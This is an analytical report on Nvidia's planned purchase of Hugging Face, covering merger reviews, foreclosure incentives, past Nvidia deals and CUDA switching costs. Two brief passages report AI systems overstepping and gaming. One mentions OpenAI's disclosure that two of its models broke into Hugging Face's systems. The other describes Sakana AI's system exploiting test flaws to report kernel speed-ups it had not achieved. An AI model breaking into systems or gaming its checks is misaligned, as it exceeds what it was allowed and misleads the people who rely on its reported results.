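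Huang promised in the announcement that Hugging Face "will remain an open platform for the entire AI ecosystem". According to DW, Delangue told CNBC that the goal was to keep running a neutral platform inside Nvidia. The specific promises are narrower than these general statements.

| Nvidia's promise | What it would still allow |
|---|---|
| Developers will not have to use Nvidia's computing | Making Nvidia's chips the default, or listing them first |
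| The platform will support open models from every builder | Ranking Nvidia's own models higher in search |
| It will keep supporting several clouds and types of chip | Making new models work on Nvidia's chips weeks before they work on others |
| Developers will choose their own inference provider | Charging higher fees to providers that use rival chips |

Nvidia has a stake in those rankings because, by its own count, it is the largest contributor of open models and data to Hugging Face, with more than 500 models.

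The announcement also does not cover the information Hugging Face gets from other companies. Model developers often show it new models before release so that its software is ready at launch, and chip makers' engineers work with its staff on support for their products. The platform's records show which companies are trying out which chips. Nvidia's sales team could use all of this information. The announcement does not specify how long the promises last or who would check them.

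EconoTimes' *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal* (2026) describes the platform under the plan as "compute-agnostic" and interprets this to mean that it would not favor Nvidia's hardware over other chips. That would be a much stronger commitment, and Nvidia's announcement does not include it.

### Where the reviews stand

The Justice Department is asking whether the purchase would let Nvidia "capture a fundamental distribution point for AI" and use it to hurt rivals, Reuters reported on 28 October, citing two unnamed people (as cited in Stan, 2026, *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports*). CNBC separately confirmed the inquiry, but not the specific questions. The department declined to comment.

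The questions overlap with a broader investigation of Nvidia that began under President Biden and continued under President Trump. It covers Nvidia's investments and sales practices, including whether Nvidia pressured customers. EconoTimes reports that the department has also looked at Nvidia's purchases of two software companies, Run:ai and SchedMD. SchedMD develops Slurm, a free program that many of the world's largest supercomputers use to schedule their work. Nvidia bought SchedMD in December 2025 and promised to keep Slurm open and neutral between vendors.

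When the companies announced the deal, The Next Web (2026) noted that it would need approval in several jurisdictions. On 4 December the deal was still awaiting clearance, and Delangue said that November's changes in Nvidia's leadership had not derailed it.

It is uncertain whether the EU can review the deal, because Hugging Face has so little revenue. The EU's main test requires at least two of the companies to each have more than €250 million of revenue within the EU, well above Hugging Face's worldwide revenue. A second test lowers that threshold to €100 million, which Hugging Face could reach only if more than three-quarters of its sales were in the EU. A national authority that has jurisdiction over the deal could still refer it to the European Commission. Britain can review the deal more easily, since the rule that probably covered Nvidia's deal with Groq requires only that one company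 be large and the other have some connection to Britain.

Nvidia already faces an antitrust investigation in France, where many of Hugging Face's staff work. The EU's highest court ruled in *Towercast* (2023) that a national authority may treat a dominant company's purchase as an abuse of dominance even if the deal was too small for merger review. The French authority could therefore act after the purchase closes, but it would first have to prove that Nvidia is dominant.

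### What Nvidia would gain from a biased platform

Competition authorities usually assess a vertical merger in three steps. They ask whether the merged company could use the input or platform it has bought to harm its rivals, whether it would profit from doing so, and whether customers would suffer. The second step is the easiest to quantify here.

Bias pays for Nvidia if

extra chip sales × gross margin on chips > platform income lost

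If Nvidia favoured its own chips so heavily that everyone left and Hugging Face lost its entire $150 million, Nvidia would need $200 million of extra chip sales a year to make up for it, at a gross margin of 75 percent (150 ÷ 0.75). That is 5,000 chips at $40,000 each. Nvidia's data centre business sold that much about every four hours in the October 2026 quarter. At the margin of 71 to 72 percent that Nvidia forecast for the following quarter, it would need about $210 million of extra sales.

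The calculation overstates the loss in one way, because Nvidia would also save the cost of running the site. It should not include the $12.9 billion purchase price, which Nvidia will have spent whatever it does with the platform afterwards.

If AI chips make up half of AMD's $8.5 billion of quarterly data centre revenue, AMD sells about $17 billion of them a year. If Nvidia picked up four-fifths of any sales that AMD lost, it would gain the extra $200 million once AMD had lost $250 million, or about 1.5 percent of its annual AI chip sales.

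The shortage is one thing that weakens this incentive. Nvidia expects it to last until at least January 2028. Until it ends, turning a developer away from AMD brings Nvidia no extra revenue, although Nvidia could still gain by keeping developers used to its products.

The other is that Nvidia makes money when people use open models. Suppose 5 percent of its data centre revenue, about $21.5 billion a year, comes from customers who run or adapt them. If a visible bias drove away 1 percent of that business, perhaps to closed models running on Google's TPUs, Nvidia would lose $215 million in sales, slightly more than the $200 million it needed to gain. The 5 percent is a guess, but the example shows why Huang's support for open models is probably sincere. According to TechSpot, he has argued that wider access increases the use of AI and therefore demand for chips.

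These figures suggest that Nvidia would lose from ruining the platform but gain from making it slightly favor Nvidia chips. A default setting that shifted a few thousand chip sales a year to Nvidia would cost the company almost nothing if nobody noticed it.

### Whether developers could leave

The models themselves are easy to move because most open licences allow anyone to copy them, and copying a small part of the collection would cover nearly all of its use. In *The AI Community Building the Future?* (2024), Cailean Osborne, Jennifer Ding and Hannah Rose Kirk studied about 348,000 models on Hugging Face and found that 1 percent of them accounted for 99 percent of downloads, while more than 70 percent had none.

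If that pattern still holds, a rival site would need only about 30,000 of the 3 million models. At an average of 50 gigabytes each, they would take up 1,500 terabytes, and storing them would cost roughly $35,000 a month at a large cloud company's list price. Delivering the files to millions of people would cost far more, but AMD or Google could easily pay for that too.

Users can also set Hugging Face's download tool to fetch models from another address. Developers in China, where the government blocks the site, already do this to reach copies hosted elsewhere. Alibaba runs a large alternative called ModelScope, but Chinese developers still publish on Hugging Face because foreign users look for models there. Moving the files to another site could take a day, but developers would keep the same audience only if those users moved together.

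That coordination problem protects the platform's owner. Suppose each of a million developers would gain $20 a year if everyone moved to a neutral site, but would lose $100 by moving alone. Nobody wants to go first, so the owner can make its site somewhat worse without losing them. There is a limit, because a few large companies acting together could start the move. Meta, Google and the leading Chinese developers publish many of the popular models, and they could announce a new site for them on the same day.

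Morningstar's *Nvidia*, an investment note on the deal, says model developers are unlikely to leave merely because of the new owner, but sees a plausible risk if Nvidia tilts the platform in its own favour. This supports the view that users would punish open favouritism, but is less reassuring about favouritism they would not detect.

Hugging Face's software is harder to replace than its files. The Transformers library's licence allows anyone to copy it and develop it separately. But engineers would have to add each new model to the copy, and after the purchase the people who know the code best will work for Nvidia. AMD would have to hire its own team or persuade others to share the cost. One partial substitute is vLLM, a popular free program for running models on servers. It has its own developers and supports AMD's chips and Google's TPUs, so a company that only wants to run a well-known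 model can often do without Hugging Face's software.

Routing has the most direct competition. OpenRouter offers a similar service, and the payments company Stripe recently bought it for more than $7 billion, Fortune reports. Stripe sells no chips and has no obvious reason to prefer one vendor's chips. A chip start-up that lost its place on Hugging Face could still reach customers through OpenRouter or sell to them directly.

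Nvidia can therefore harm rivals more easily through the order of search results, the default choice of provider and the timing of support for new models than through more visible steps, such as removing a competitor's models. A developer who finds that a model runs badly on an AMD chip can't easily tell whether the cause is AMD, the model or a decision inside Nvidia.

### Who would be harmed

Even if Hugging Face successfully steered users toward Nvidia's chips, Nvidia's share of overall chip sales would rise only slightly. For example, if Nvidia had 60 percent of the market and two rivals had 20 percent each, the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), a measure of market concentration, would be 4,400. If Hugging Face moved 2 percent of each rival's sales to Nvidia, the shares would become 60.8, 19.6 and 19.6 percent, and the index would rise by about 65 points. A court would be unlikely to find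 an increase that small alarming.

Small buyers matter most here, but they have little effect on the average because most sales of rival AI chips go to a few very large buyers, which choose hardware after months of their own tests. A company with ten engineers is more likely to accept whatever works first, so small buyers gain most from any tool that makes another chip easy to try.

The purchase may also benefit users. Nvidia can give the site more computing power and engineers. Hugging Face had a recent reason to want them, because OpenAI disclosed in July that two of its AI models had broken into Hugging Face's systems, according to DW. An S&P Global analyst quoted in Axios' *Nvidia aims to broaden its AI dominance with Hugging Face deal* (2026) said that Hugging Face probably needed more money to grow. Delangue wants to reach 100 million users within a few years, up from 18 million now.

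These benefits are real but don't obviously require a merger. Hugging Face was close to making a profit, had less than a year earlier turned down half a billion dollars, and had worked with Nvidia by contract since 2023. The merger also can't lower prices much, the usual benefit of a vertical merger, because most of the platform is already free. If Nvidia made the rest free, users would save $150 million a year, or about 0.03 percent of what they spend on Nvidia's data centre products.

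### The Chicago objection

Economists and lawyers at the University of Chicago argued from the 1950s onwards that a monopolist has nothing to gain by taking over a second market, because there is only one monopoly profit to collect and the monopolist can already collect it. Aaron Director and Edward Levi set out what economists call the single monopoly profit theory in 1956, and Robert Bork made it famous in *The Antitrust Paradox* (1978).

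Suppose a customer will pay $100 for a chip together with access to a catalogue of models. A monopolist makes the chip for $20. Competing websites offer the catalogue at its cost of $10, so the monopolist can charge $90 for the chip and earn $70. Now suppose the monopolist buys the only catalogue and raises its price to $30. The customer will then pay no more than $70 for the chip. The monopolist earns $50 on the chip and $20 on the catalogue, the same $70 in total.

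On this view, Nvidia must have bought Hugging Face because it expects to run the company better or to increase demand for chips. The theory also predicts that Nvidia will keep the catalogue cheap and good, since a better catalogue lets it charge more for chips. That fits much of what Huang has said.

The result depends on everyone buying the catalogue together with the monopolist's chip, but many people use Hugging Face with AMD's or Google's chips, or with no chip of their own. Michael Whinston showed in *Tying, Foreclosure, and Exclusion* (1990) that a monopolist can gain by excluding rivals from a second market if some customers use the second product alone and the rivals need large scale to survive.

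A second reply, which fits Nvidia better, is that the example has only one period and nothing in it threatens the chip monopoly. Dennis Carlton and Michael Waldman showed in *The Strategic Use of Tying* (2002) that a monopolist may take over a complementary product to protect its first market, because a rival already established in the complementary market could later challenge the monopoly. They had in mind Microsoft, which attacked the Netscape web browser partly because programs written for a browser could have run on any operating system. A neutral catalogue and router could similarly make it unimportant which chip a customer uses.

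Nvidia earns so much that even a small reduction in the risk of losing profit to rivals would be worthwhile. At the October 2026 rate, its operating profit is $310 billion a year. Suppose rivals could eventually take a quarter of that if developers found their chips easy to use. Reducing the chance of that loss by one percentage point would be worth 0.01 × 0.25 × $310 billion, or $775 million a year, which is five times Hugging Face's revenue.

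The first monopoly faces a real threat from large customers that are developing their own chips. Fortune (2026) links the purchase to this work, which has led Nvidia to look to open-weight models as a core source of future revenue. But this explanation fits either theory. Helping thousands of smaller companies use AI creates customers for Nvidia who have no chips of their own, which is ordinary competition. It would become exclusion if Nvidia also made it harder for those companies to choose another vendor.

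Carlton and Waldman prove that the motive can exist. They can't show how much Hugging Face matters to AMD's prospects, and without that estimate the $775 million is only an illustration. The Justice Department could look for better evidence in Nvidia's internal papers on the price. To earn a 10 percent return on $12.9 billion, Nvidia needs about $1.3 billion of profit a year, almost nine times Hugging Face's revenue, so its managers must have written down where they expected the money to come from.

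### Reflection AI

Nvidia may also buy a developer of the models that Hugging Face hosts. Stan reports that Nvidia was in talks with Reflection AI in late October 2026 about a takeover or a larger investment. Former Google DeepMind researchers founded Reflection in 2024 to build leading open models in the United States. Reflection raised $2 billion in October 2025 at a valuation of $8 billion, with Nvidia among the investors.

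On its own, buying Reflection would barely change concentration in the market for models, because Reflection has little revenue. The purchase could reduce concentration later, because a well-funded American developer would give customers an alternative to the Chinese start-ups that receive most of what American companies spend on open models. Chip vendors are among the few investors that gain when a developer gives its models away.

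Combining Nvidia's own model with Hugging Face is more troubling, because a platform owner with an expensive model to promote has a stronger reason to adjust the rankings. Nvidia could also design the model to suit its own chips. Its latest GPUs can calculate directly in a compact number format called NVFP4, and a model released in that format loses some of its speed on hardware that can't. Nvidia could do this without requiring anyone to use its chips, so it would still be keeping its promises of openness.

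A larger minority stake would give Nvidia less control than a takeover and would probably attract less scrutiny.

### Mellanox, Arm and Run:ai

Authorities have judged three earlier Nvidia deals by much the same test, with different results.

| Company | Agreed | Price | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mellanox | March 2019 | About $7 billion | Completed in April 2020, with conditions in China |
| Arm | September 2020 | $40 billion | Abandoned in February 2022 |
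| Run:ai | April 2024 | Reportedly $700 million | Completed in December 2024, without EU conditions |
| Hugging Face | September 2026 | $12.9 billion | Awaiting clearance |

Mellanox made the equipment that links processors into one large computer. Critics feared that Nvidia would make its GPUs work badly with other companies' networks, or Mellanox's networks work badly with other companies' processors. The European Commission cleared Nvidia's purchase of Mellanox unconditionally in December 2019, after concluding that Nvidia would not be able to shut out rivals profitably.

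China's market regulator, SAMR, approved Nvidia's purchase of Mellanox in April 2020 on conditions that were to last at least six years. Nvidia could not force customers to buy GPUs and network equipment together, and it had to supply both to China on fair terms. It also had to keep its products compatible with rivals' products, give those rivals information about new products within 90 days, and protect confidential information they shared with it.

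SAMR opened an investigation in December 2024. In September 2025 it announced a preliminary finding that Nvidia had broken both the conditions and China's antitrust law, and said it would investigate further. Nvidia replied that it complied with the law in all respects. SAMR did not say which condition Nvidia had broken, but a likely candidate is the promise to supply China, which US export controls had made impossible to keep for Nvidia's best chips. SAMR also made the announcement during US-China trade talks in Madrid. The finding is therefore poor evidence that Nvidia had tied its products together.

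Other signs suggest that the original worry was reasonable. Reuters reported in December 2024 that the European Commission was asking companies whether Nvidia bundled its GPUs with its network equipment, which is close to the conduct the Commission had considered unlikely five years earlier. These questions did not establish that Nvidia was bundling, and the Commission had not opened a formal case. By then, the networking business had grown beyond what reviewers could have measured in 2019. In the quarter to July 2026, Nvidia took in about $16 billion from network equipment, more than twice what it had paid for Mellanox.

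Arm designs the basic architecture of the processors in nearly all smartphones and licenses it to hundreds of companies, many of them Nvidia's competitors. Nvidia promised to keep licensing to everyone if it bought Arm. Britain's CMA rejected an offer of conduct commitments in August 2021 because it did not believe they would solve the problem. The FTC sued to block the deal that December, arguing that Nvidia could use Arm to weaken rivals and would see the confidential plans they shared with Arm. The companies cancelled the agreement on 8 February 2022, according to Nvidia (2022), and Arm's owner, SoftBank, kept a $1.25 billion advance payment.

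Arm listed its shares in September 2023 at a value of about $54.5 billion. Nvidia still designs Arm-based processors under licence, so it can get the main commercial benefit it had wanted without owning Arm.

Run:ai makes software that divides a company's GPUs among its users. Nvidia's purchase of Run:ai fell below the EU's size thresholds, but Italy used a national power to examine small deals and referred it to the European Commission. Nvidia challenged the referral in court. The Commission found that Nvidia was probably dominant in data centre GPUs, but cleared the deal because Run:ai had no significant market position and customers could use other software that works with Nvidia's chips or write their own.

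Nvidia said it would make Run:ai's software open source so that it could be used beyond Nvidia hardware. In April 2025 it released the KAI Scheduler, the part that decides which job runs on which GPU, under a licence that lets anyone adapt it, but it kept other parts of the commercial product closed.

The Arm and Run:ai deals differed in whether customers had a substitute. A phone maker would have had to rewrite years of software to replace Arm's architecture, but a company could replace Run:ai in months. Hugging Face has some features of each. Nearly every open-model developer and several chip rivals use it and share plans with it, as Arm's licensees did, but most of what it offers is free to copy. Similarly, when Microsoft bought GitHub, the leading website for sharing source code, for $7.5 billion in 2018, the Commission cleared the deal because it believed developers would switch to another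 site if Microsoft made GitHub less open.

### What promises of openness are worth

GitHub's history since then is mildly encouraging for Hugging Face. Microsoft's competitors still keep their code on GitHub, and since 2024 its coding assistant has offered models from Anthropic and Google. But GitHub became less independent after its chief executive announced his departure in August 2025, when Microsoft did not replace him and moved the company into its AI division. GitHub mostly stayed neutral because Microsoft earned more from a site that everyone used, and Nvidia will have to make the same calculation about Hugging Face.

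A promise in a blog post gives rivals little to enforce. The FTC can act against companies that deceive the public, and it has done so over broken privacy promises, but it would need a statement specific enough to be false. Nvidia could make its own chips the default and still truthfully say that it doesn't require them.

A settlement with the Justice Department would be stronger, because a court can punish a company that breaks it. In 2011, Google bought ITA, whose software many travel websites used to search for flights. The department's settlement required Google to continue licensing the software for five years and to keep rivals' data away from its own travel business. This gave those websites time to find alternatives. Google closed one of the services that let outside developers search fares with ITA's technology in 2018, after the settlement had expired.

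Conduct conditions work badly when the victims are afraid to complain. Live Nation, the concert promoter, merged with Ticketmaster in 2010 under a consent decree that barred it from punishing venues that chose another ticket seller. In 2019 the Justice Department said that Live Nation had repeatedly violated the decree. The department had the decree extended by five and a half years, and in 2024 it sued to break up the company. A small cloud company that depends on Nvidia for scarce chips might also be afraid to report a biased ranking.

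Contracts with individual rivals avoid some of these problems, because each rival can sue on its own behalf. Nvidia raised concerns about Microsoft's purchase of the games company Activision Blizzard, then supported the deal in February 2023 after Microsoft signed a ten-year agreement to make its games available on Nvidia's streaming service. AMD or Cerebras could ask for a similar agreement on software support, but it would protect only companies that exist now and have something to bargain with.

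The conditions that China imposed on Nvidia's purchase of Mellanox are a useful model for the terms of a Hugging Face deal, though not for their enforcement. They set deadlines for sharing information, which are easier to check than a duty to be neutral. Equivalent conditions for Hugging Face would require Nvidia to publish how it ranks models, give rival chip makers new code on the same day as its own engineers, and keep rivals' plans from its product teams. An outside engineer would have to test compliance regularly, because ranking rules can change overnight.

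Nvidia could also give up some of its control. In 2022, Meta transferred PyTorch, the programming framework on which most AI models run, to an independent foundation, and AMD, Google and Microsoft joined its board. If Nvidia did the same with the Transformers library, its rivals would not have to trust its intentions for the software, although Nvidia would still control search and routing.

The Next Web proposes testing whether Nvidia keeps its word by checking whether models and tools for competing chips stay as easy to publish and find as they are today. Early results would be unreliable. If the deal closes in the first half of 2027 and chips remain scarce until January 2028, Nvidia will have little to gain from favouring its own products for most of its first year as owner. A commitment would have to last well beyond the shortage to restrain Nvidia when it has unsold chips and a reason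 to steer developers towards them.

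## CUDA and the cost of leaving Nvidia's software

CUDA is the software platform that programmers use to write code for Nvidia's chips. Code tuned for it runs more slowly on other vendors' chips, or doesn't run at all. The largest AI developers have already paid to adapt their software to several kinds of chip, but a small company may need a discount of more than 20 percent to make switching worthwhile. AI systems that write chip code are lowering the cost of adapting software, though this had no visible effect on Nvidia's sales and margins as of late 2026. France and the United States have investigated Nvidia's conduct for years, but neither had announced charges by early December 2026.

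### What CUDA consists of

Nvidia introduced CUDA in 2006 so that programs other than games could use the many small processors in a graphics chip. It has grown into several layers of software, and rivals have had to build their own version of each.

| Layer | What it does | Nvidia | AMD | Google's TPU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | Lets a programmer write kernels, the small functions that thousands of threads run at once | CUDA C++ | HIP | Pallas |
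| Compiler | Turns the code into instructions for a particular chip | NVCC | ROCm compiler | XLA |
| Libraries | Supply ready-made kernels for common operations and for moving data between chips | cuBLAS, cuDNN, NCCL | rocBLAS, MIOpen, RCCL | XLA generates most of these |
| Framework | Lets a researcher describe a model without writing kernels | PyTorch, JAX | PyTorch, JAX | JAX, and PyTorch through an adapter |

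Most AI researchers work only in a framework such as PyTorch. When they multiply two matrices, PyTorch calls a kernel from cuBLAS on an Nvidia chip and one from AMD's library on an AMD chip, so the same program often runs on both. Switching to AMD is harder when AMD has no fast kernel for an operation, or when a company has written its own kernels in CUDA.

A compiled CUDA program does not run on an AMD chip because Nvidia's compiler, NVCC, produces instructions that only Nvidia's chips can execute. A programmer who has the source code can translate it into AMD's HIP language, which copies CUDA's function names almost one for one. A free AMD tool does most of the renaming, but it can't convert passages written directly in PTX, the low-level language that NVCC translates CUDA code into before producing the chip's instructions. Some of the most heavily tuned programs contain PTX, including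 the code that DeepSeek used to train its V3 model.

Translated code often runs slowly because programmers tuned the original for one chip. Nvidia's H100 has 228 kilobytes of fast shared memory in each processing unit, while AMD's MI300X has 64, so a kernel that handles data in 128-kilobyte blocks has to be redesigned for the AMD chip. *HipKittens* (Hu et al., 2025) describes a subtler difference. The fastest kernels on recent Nvidia chips assign some threads to fetch data and others to calculate. AMD's chips divide their registers, the fastest memory, equally among threads, so threads that only fetch data tie up registers they barely use.

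Even moving software between two generations of Nvidia chips takes work. *FlashAttention-3* (Shah et al., 2024) reports that the previous version of a widely used kernel reached only 35 percent of the H100's peak speed, and that a rewrite raised this to as much as 75 percent. But engineers usually do this work for Nvidia's chips first, because most users have them.

Nvidia's licence for CUDA also forbids reverse-engineering compiled code to run it on other companies' chips. The clause does not stop anyone from translating their own source code. To defend copying CUDA's function names, AMD can cite *Google v. Oracle* (2021), in which the US Supreme Court held that Google's copying of similar declarations from Java was fair use.

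### Racks and networks sold as one system

Nvidia increasingly sells complete racks. Its Vera Rubin NVL72 joins 72 GPUs and 36 of Nvidia's own general-purpose processors through NVLink, an Nvidia connection many times faster than the ordinary network between racks. Nvidia also offers its Spectrum-6 network switches as part of the platform. By November 2026 the NVL72 was shipping to CoreWeave, Nebius, Microsoft, Oracle and even Google, according to secwatch.observer.

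A buyer can't put AMD's GPUs into such a rack, so a rival has to match the whole system. AMD responded with Helios, a rack of 72 of its own GPUs, and joined other companies in developing UALink, an open alternative to NVLink. Since May 2025 Nvidia has let other companies link their processors through NVLink, though such a system still contains Nvidia parts. Amazon plans to support NVLink in a future version of its Trainium chip, which would leave a competing chip dependent on Nvidia's technology.

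Integration has benefits, since a large model runs across many chips that constantly exchange data. The competition problem arises if Nvidia uses prices to push customers into buying everything from it. For example, a customer might plan to spend $82 on Nvidia's GPUs and $18 on its networking, roughly the proportions of Nvidia's data centre sales. If Nvidia offers 5 percent off the whole order for buying both, the customer pays $95. A rival network maker then has to charge less than $13, 28 percent below Nvidia's original networking price, to win the sale.

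American courts would probably allow this bundled discount. In *Cascade Health v. PeaceHealth* (2008), a federal appeals court subtracted the whole discount from the price of the product that faced competition and asked whether the remainder covered that product's cost. Here the remainder is $13, which is more than the $4.50 the networking costs Nvidia at a 75 percent margin.

### Switching costs and network effects

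*Coordination and Lock-In* (2007), a survey by Joseph Farrell and Paul Klemperer, distinguishes switching costs, which tie a customer to its own past choices, from network effects, which tie it to the choices of others. CUDA has both, because a company that leaves must rewrite its code and also loses access to the tools that other CUDA users have built and the engineers they have trained. Nvidia cites the network effect as a strength in its annual report, telling investors that more developers make the platform more valuable to customers.

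Lock-in can leave customers no worse off overall, because vendors compete to win them before they are locked in. If vendors expect to earn an extra $30 from each locked-in customer, they will cut their first price by up to $30 to attract one. Nvidia gave CUDA away and made it work on cheap gaming cards, so students could learn it on computers they already owned. But few companies were competing for AI programmers at the time, and a buyer who arrives in 2026 is too late for the early bargain. Farrell and Klemperer conclude that incompatibility more often weakens competition than strengthens it, and favour policies that cautiously promote compatibility.

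They also find that switching costs can make small-scale entry easier. A vendor with many locked-in customers would lose a lot by cutting its price for everyone, so it may keep the price high and let an entrant have some of the new customers. Switching costs do discourage entrants from trying to take the vendor's existing customers. Cerebras, which sells mainly to customers who need unusually fast answers, fits this pattern.

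A developer that trains a new model usually starts from the software it used for the last one, so the rapid turnover of chips weakens lock-in less than one might expect.

### A worked example

Suppose a company spends B dollars a year on Nvidia's chips. Moving to a rival's equally fast chips costs P dollars once, plus M dollars a year to maintain the new code. Over T years, moving pays if the rival's discount d satisfies

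d > (P + M × T) ÷ (B × T)

A company that spends $1 billion a year on chips would pay $210 million over three years to leave CUDA if porting its software cost $150 million and upkeep cost $20 million a year. It would need a discount of more than 7 percent on its $3 billion chip bill over that time to save money by switching.

The required discount is higher if the ported code runs more slowly. At nine-tenths of the original speed, the company needs 11 percent more chips for the same work, and the discount has to exceed 16 percent. The costs in the table are invented, and they rise with the size of the company, but more slowly than its chip bill.

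| Chips per year | Porting cost | Upkeep per year | Discount needed at equal speed | Discount needed if code runs 10% slower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | $300 million | $50 million | 1.5% | 11% |
| $1 billion | $150 million | $20 million | 7% | 16% |
| $100 million | $40 million | $8 million | 21% | 29% |
| $10 million | $10 million | $2 million | 53% | 58% |

Large buyers leave Nvidia first because a kernel costs the same to write whether it runs on a hundred chips or a million. They can also move one job at a time. If half of the billion-dollar company's chips run a single popular model, it might port only that model for $30 million plus $5 million a year. Over three years, the port would cost $45 million and the bill for those chips would be $1.5 billion, so a 3 percent discount on rival chips would cover the cost of porting.

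Share purchases and guarantees can act as discounts for selected customers. If Nvidia instead had to charge all its customers the same price, the large buyers' ability to leave would protect everyone. Switching costs make selective discounts more profitable than they would be if every customer could easily move.

### Measured performance on other chips

The research firm SemiAnalysis spent five months testing AMD's MI300X against Nvidia's H100 and H200, and published the results in December 2024. The AMD chip's specified peak speed was about a third higher. When multiplying large matrices of 16-bit numbers, it reached about 620 trillion operations a second, 47 percent of that peak, while Nvidia's chips reached about 720 trillion, or 73 percent of theirs. SemiAnalysis ran into many bugs and blamed AMD's software for the shortfall.

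AMD had narrowed the gap by June 2025, when it first entered MLPerf's training tests, an industry benchmark to which vendors submit their own results. The task was to fine-tune a Llama model with 70 billion weights until it reached a set quality. AMD said a machine with eight of its MI325X chips finished up to 8 percent faster than the average H200 machine. The MI325X has the same one-third advantage on paper as the MI300X, so AMD was still getting less out of its hardware than Nvidia was. AMD's own engineers also ran the tests on a task they knew in advance, so an ordinary customer would probably do worse.

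In November 2025, Artificial Analysis tested chips under conditions closer to an ordinary customer's. It rented them at public prices and served a 70-billion-weight Llama model with vLLM, the free program for running models, at 30 tokens a second for each user. A million tokens cost $1.06 on the H100, $2.24 on the MI300X and $5.13 on Google's sixth-generation TPU. The test mainly measures what a buyer would have paid without negotiated prices or its own software, at a time when vLLM's support for TPUs was still new. Anthropic has both advantages, and would hardly have committed hundreds of billions of dollars to TPUs if it faced costs like these.

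By February 2026, AMD's main weakness had moved to combinations of techniques. SemiAnalysis found in *InferenceX v2* that AMD's MI355X could compete with Nvidia's B200 on some inference work using 8-bit numbers. The MI355X fell well behind when the testers combined 4-bit numbers with methods for spreading a model over many chips. AMD supported each technique separately, but large developers use them together.

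### Tools that work across chips

Triton, a programming language that OpenAI released in 2021, lets an engineer write one kernel and compile it for Nvidia's or AMD's chips. In 2024, engineers from IBM and Meta replaced every CUDA kernel in two small language models with Triton versions. On an H100, the models ran at 76 to 78 percent of their former speed.

*The Anatomy of a Triton Attention Kernel* (Ringlein and colleagues at IBM, 2025) describes a portable kernel for attention, the operation through which a model relates each token to earlier ones. The first, generic version reached 19.7 percent of the speed of the best available kernel. The team raised this to 105.9 percent by changing the algorithm, searching automatically for good settings and adapting the surrounding server software. The final kernel also performs well on AMD's chips. Portable code can therefore be fast, but it took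 specialists to achieve this for a single operation.

TPUs have been harder to use with PyTorch because Google built them around its own frameworks. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Google was working with Meta to make PyTorch run fully on TPUs. This helps Google sell its chips and gives Meta another supplier to bargain with.

Nvidia promotes its system as portable, calling it "the only platform that runs in every cloud". A company that adapts its code to Trainium can rent those chips only from Amazon, so it may come to depend on Amazon instead of Nvidia. The argument is weaker against AMD's chips, which several cloud companies offer, and against TPUs since Oracle began selling access to them.

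### Developers that use several kinds of chip

Anthropic, which runs Claude on Nvidia's GPUs, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium, reported that in August and September 2025 three overlapping bugs made some of Claude's answers worse. One was a faulty setting on TPU servers that occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. Another came from Google's XLA compiler, where a fast method for picking the most likely next tokens sometimes returned wrong results. This happened only with certain batch sizes and model settings, so Anthropic's tests had missed it. Upkeep in the worked example covers problems like these, which continue long after the first version works.

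Chinese developers have the strongest reason to leave Nvidia because export controls limit what they can buy from it. The Financial Times reported in August 2025, citing unnamed people, that DeepSeek had failed to complete a training run on Huawei's Ascend chips and had gone back to Nvidia's for training, while using Huawei's for inference. In January 2026 Zhipu said it had trained an image model, GLM-Image, entirely on Huawei's chips. That is a smaller job than training a leading language model, but it shows that some models can be trained without Nvidia's chips.

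Moving inference off Nvidia's chips is generally easier than moving training. A finished model uses a limited set of operations, and engineers can compare its outputs on the new chip with those on the old one. A training run lasts weeks on thousands of chips, and a small numerical error can spoil it without causing an obvious failure.

### Whether AI-written code is eroding the lock-in

Writing kernels is a good task for AI because a computer can check the results. It runs the new kernel and the old one on the same inputs, compares their outputs and times both.

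Early results were poor. *KernelBench* (Ouyang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models could write faster kernels for 250 PyTorch programs while producing the same results. The best models matched or beat PyTorch's speed in fewer than 20 percent of cases. The same month, the Japanese company Sakana AI announced that its system had made CUDA kernels 10 to 100 times faster. Outside programmers found that one kernel with a reported 150-fold speed-up was about three times slower, and Sakana acknowledged that its system had exploited flaws in the tests.

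Companies with better tests soon got useful results. Google DeepMind reported in May 2025 that its AlphaEvolve system had made an important kernel used to train Gemini 23 percent faster, which cut Gemini's total training time by 1 percent. By the end of the year, Meta's *KernelEvolve* (2025) described a system that solved all 250 KernelBench problems correctly and wrote working versions of 160 PyTorch operations for each of three kinds of hardware. Meta uses the system for Nvidia's chips, AMD's chips and its own. It said work that had taken engineers weeks now took hours.

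AI could greatly reduce switching costs. If it removed three-quarters of the porting and upkeep costs in the example, the company that spends $100 million a year would need a discount of just over 5 percent instead of 21 percent. But if its code still ran 10 percent slower, it would need about 15 percent. AI would therefore have to write code for the rival's chip that is fast as well as correct.

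*MultiKernelBench* (Wen and colleagues, 2025) tested seven AI models on 285 kernel-writing tasks for Nvidia's GPUs, Google's TPUs and Huawei's chips, and found that they did worse on hardware that was rarer in their training data. CUDA's popularity therefore helped Nvidia, because programmers had published so much code for it. Models have improved greatly since then, and a chip vendor can train or prompt them with its own manuals and examples. Nvidia can also use AI to tune its kernels, so rivals narrow the gap only if AI helps them more. They probably have more to gain, because engineers have already spent nearly twenty years tuning code for Nvidia's chips.

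AI is therefore reducing the cost of leaving Nvidia's software, and the evidence is strongest for large companies that can build thorough tests. There is much less evidence that customers are leaving as a result. Nvidia's sales have grown fastest among neoclouds and other enterprises, which are least able to write their own kernels. During a shortage, though, these customers might have bought Nvidia's chips even if switching had been free. Network effects may also persist after porting costs fall, since a company still needs to hire people who know the new chip and find a cloud that rents it.

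### The French investigation

French officials raided Nvidia's local offices in September 2023 as part of an inquiry into cloud computing. That inquiry later became a separate case about Nvidia. On 9 July 2026 Umberto Berkani, who heads the French competition authority's investigation staff, told reporters that they were "nearing the end" (Stanciuc, 2026, *France’s antitrust probe into Nvidia is nearing its end, regulator says*). He gave no date for a ruling, and the authority had not announced one by early December.

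The authority has not published its allegations, but its earlier work indicates its concerns. Digital Policy Alert's *France* summarises the authority's 28 June 2024 report on generative AI, which examined how large companies were consolidating their power in the early stages of the supply chain. The report warned about the industry's dependence on CUDA and raised concerns about Nvidia's investments in AI cloud companies such as CoreWeave. The authority was therefore looking at software and financing together two years before Nvidia's largest guarantees. The Autorité de la concurrence's *Competition & AI* describes the risk of lock-in by dominant companies as "very real".

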